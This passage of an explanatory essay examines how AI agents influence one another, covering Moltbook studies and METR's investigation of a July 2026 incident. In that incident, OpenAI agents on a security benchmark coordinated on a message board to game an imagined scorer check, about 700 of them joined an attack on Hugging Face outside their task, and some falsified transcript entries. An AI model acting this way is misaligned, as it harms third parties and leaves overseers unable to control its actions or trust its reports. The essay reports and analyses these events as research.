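Li and colleagues' test of feedback has a better baseline. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, identified the three highest-scoring and the three lowest-scoring, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the popular ones and away from the unpopular ones. They then repeated the calculation with the scores shuffled, which preserves any change over time but removes the link with votes. The real and shuffled results were almost the same.

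The test can detect an effect only if the scores differ and the agents read them. More than half of the posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data received no upvotes, so many of the rankings may have been arbitrary. The agents' checklist didn't include looking for replies to their own posts until March, after Li and colleagues had published. The votes may have had no effect because most agents never looked at them.

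Conversation had little measurable effect either. Li and colleagues compared the 20 posts an agent made before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it made afterwards. On average, the later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones were. The changes in similarity looked much the same for random posts from the same day. However, many comments had little to do with the post above them. A classifier found no argumentative connection in 65 per cent of cases. In 86 per cent of threads with comments, no comment received a reply.

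Feng and colleagues did find one sign of contagion. After a hostile post, 13.7 per cent of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6 per cent after other posts. The topic could explain the difference, because some subjects attract hostility in both posts and comments.

### Human owners and short memories

Human owners may account for some of the variety. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 accounts on the social network X linked to agents, and nearly every account was linked to only one agent. Each owner can give an agent its own persona and tasks, or tell it what to post. But the personas barely predicted what agents wrote, so different personas alone probably don't explain the lack of a common direction. Owners can also make agents appear to act together. Feng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ning Li, *The Moltbook Illusion*, which found that people had started many of Moltbook's viral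 episodes.

Some accounts may hardly use a language model. The most active persistent agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which suggests a script sending messages in bulk, and a script can't drift in response to what it reads.

Short memories would explain why agents could respond to a new checklist at once but show little lasting influence from one another. An agent that starts each visit with no record of the previous one has the current checklist in its context, but not last week's conversation. Similarly, in Vaid's experiments, an accepted shortcut had a clear effect on later problems only while it stayed in the agent's context. However, sources disagree about memory on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues say that the agents keep no memory between sessions, while Li and colleagues list memory as one of the platform's features.

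The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments had no memory and still reached agreement, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Their prompts listed everyone's current opinion on a single question, whereas Moltbook's agents saw posts on many subjects and had nothing in particular to agree on.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's agents shared a goal and had a reason to read each other's messages. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They examined over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning.

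OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks, and each was meant to work alone. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be exploited in the required way. On 8 July, one agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a place where other agents could see its messages and asked for ideas.

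Within six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How aims and habits spread

The agents mainly wanted a passing score on tasks they couldn't complete. They had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that the automatic scorer would check how they reached their answers, but OpenAI's version made no such check. Agents that read the paper separately could make the same mistake because they shared a source, but the belief also spread from agent to agent. The agent that founded the board told a newcomer with the same task that the scorer was strict, and the newcomer went on to coordinate hundreds of others.

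Much of the agents' collective work, including the attack, was an attempt to learn about or get round this imagined check. The agents did correct some other errors through the board. When their working environments began to restart unexpectedly, one agent predicted when the next restarts would come, and others quickly rejected the prediction after it failed. The belief about the scorer was harder to test, because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer.

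METR could sometimes distinguish independent invention from copying by reading the agents' reasoning. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea because the main list had become too long. METR believes this second agent had not seen the first mailbox. Some hours later, a third agent looked at a mailbox and explicitly decided to adopt the convention. The first two agents behaved alike because they had similar training and the same problem, whereas another agent's work influenced the third.

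A few agents had much more influence than others. The main coordinator sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received an assignment that traced back to it.

Agents also put pressure on each other. One had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its task, then tried to delay. Another urged it to keep its promise for the group's benefit, and the first agent's reasoning shows that it decided to go ahead. METR did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

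### Joining and refusing

The attack grew out of the search for information about the scorer. On 11 July, participation rose from about 20 per cent of agents on the board to over 90 per cent after one agent reported a way in and another confirmed it. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly.

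METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with more than one reason possible per agent. Information about the scorer or access to it appeared in 97 cases, a direct assignment or division of labour in 25, and a wish to help other agents in 21. Most therefore seem to have joined without an order, although they had read about the opportunity on the board.

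Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but METR found that this very rarely limited what they did. One agent judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but continued in other ways. In a separate case, an agent asked on the board for permission to email a real researcher for access to data, and the agents dropped the idea because of ethical concerns. Agents could therefore use the board to spread restraint as well as participation.

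### What the case can't separate

The agents shared at least three things that could have produced the joint behaviour. Nearly all ran on the same model, they faced the same kind of task and scorer, and they read the same board. Their training may also have encouraged them to work together. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases.

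The timing is good evidence that the board influenced the agents. The model and the benchmark did not change on 11 July, so they can't explain why hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face within a few hours. But the messages could only have had this effect on agents that were disposed to act on them.

Each cause may not have a fixed share. Suppose 2 per cent of isolated agents would have attacked whichever of two models they ran on, and access to a board raises this to 90 per cent with one model and 10 per cent with the other. The board's effect is 88 percentage points with the first model and 8 with the second. Measuring such effects requires an independent baseline, with the same agents and tasks but no board, and runs with other models.

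The records contain no such baseline. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had interacted with the board. The tens of thousands of other agents would be an imperfect comparison even if their transcripts were available, because agents usually found the board after getting stuck on an impossible task and looking for a way to cheat. There was also only one main board, with one history, so nobody knows whether the agents would choose the same target if the episode were repeated.

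The two models may have differed in how often their agents joined the attack. The search found 1,074 transcripts from the unreleased model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol accounted for about 10 per cent of these agents but only about 5 per cent of those in the attack. If both figures are right, roughly 30 per cent of the Sol agents took part, compared with 60 per cent of the others. But the 5 per cent is approximate, and the Sol agents may have been running at different times from the others.

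METR's investigators warn that their account may contain errors. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often accepted the agents' perspective. They think it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, and they couldn't rule out that the model, which had taken part in the incident, deceived them. The transcripts cover just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. About 7 per cent of the transcripts include entries that agents had falsified, although all the cases METR found were small tests.

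Participation fell on 12 July mainly because a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. The decline therefore doesn't show that the agents had become less inclined to participate. METR also could not run new tests on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.
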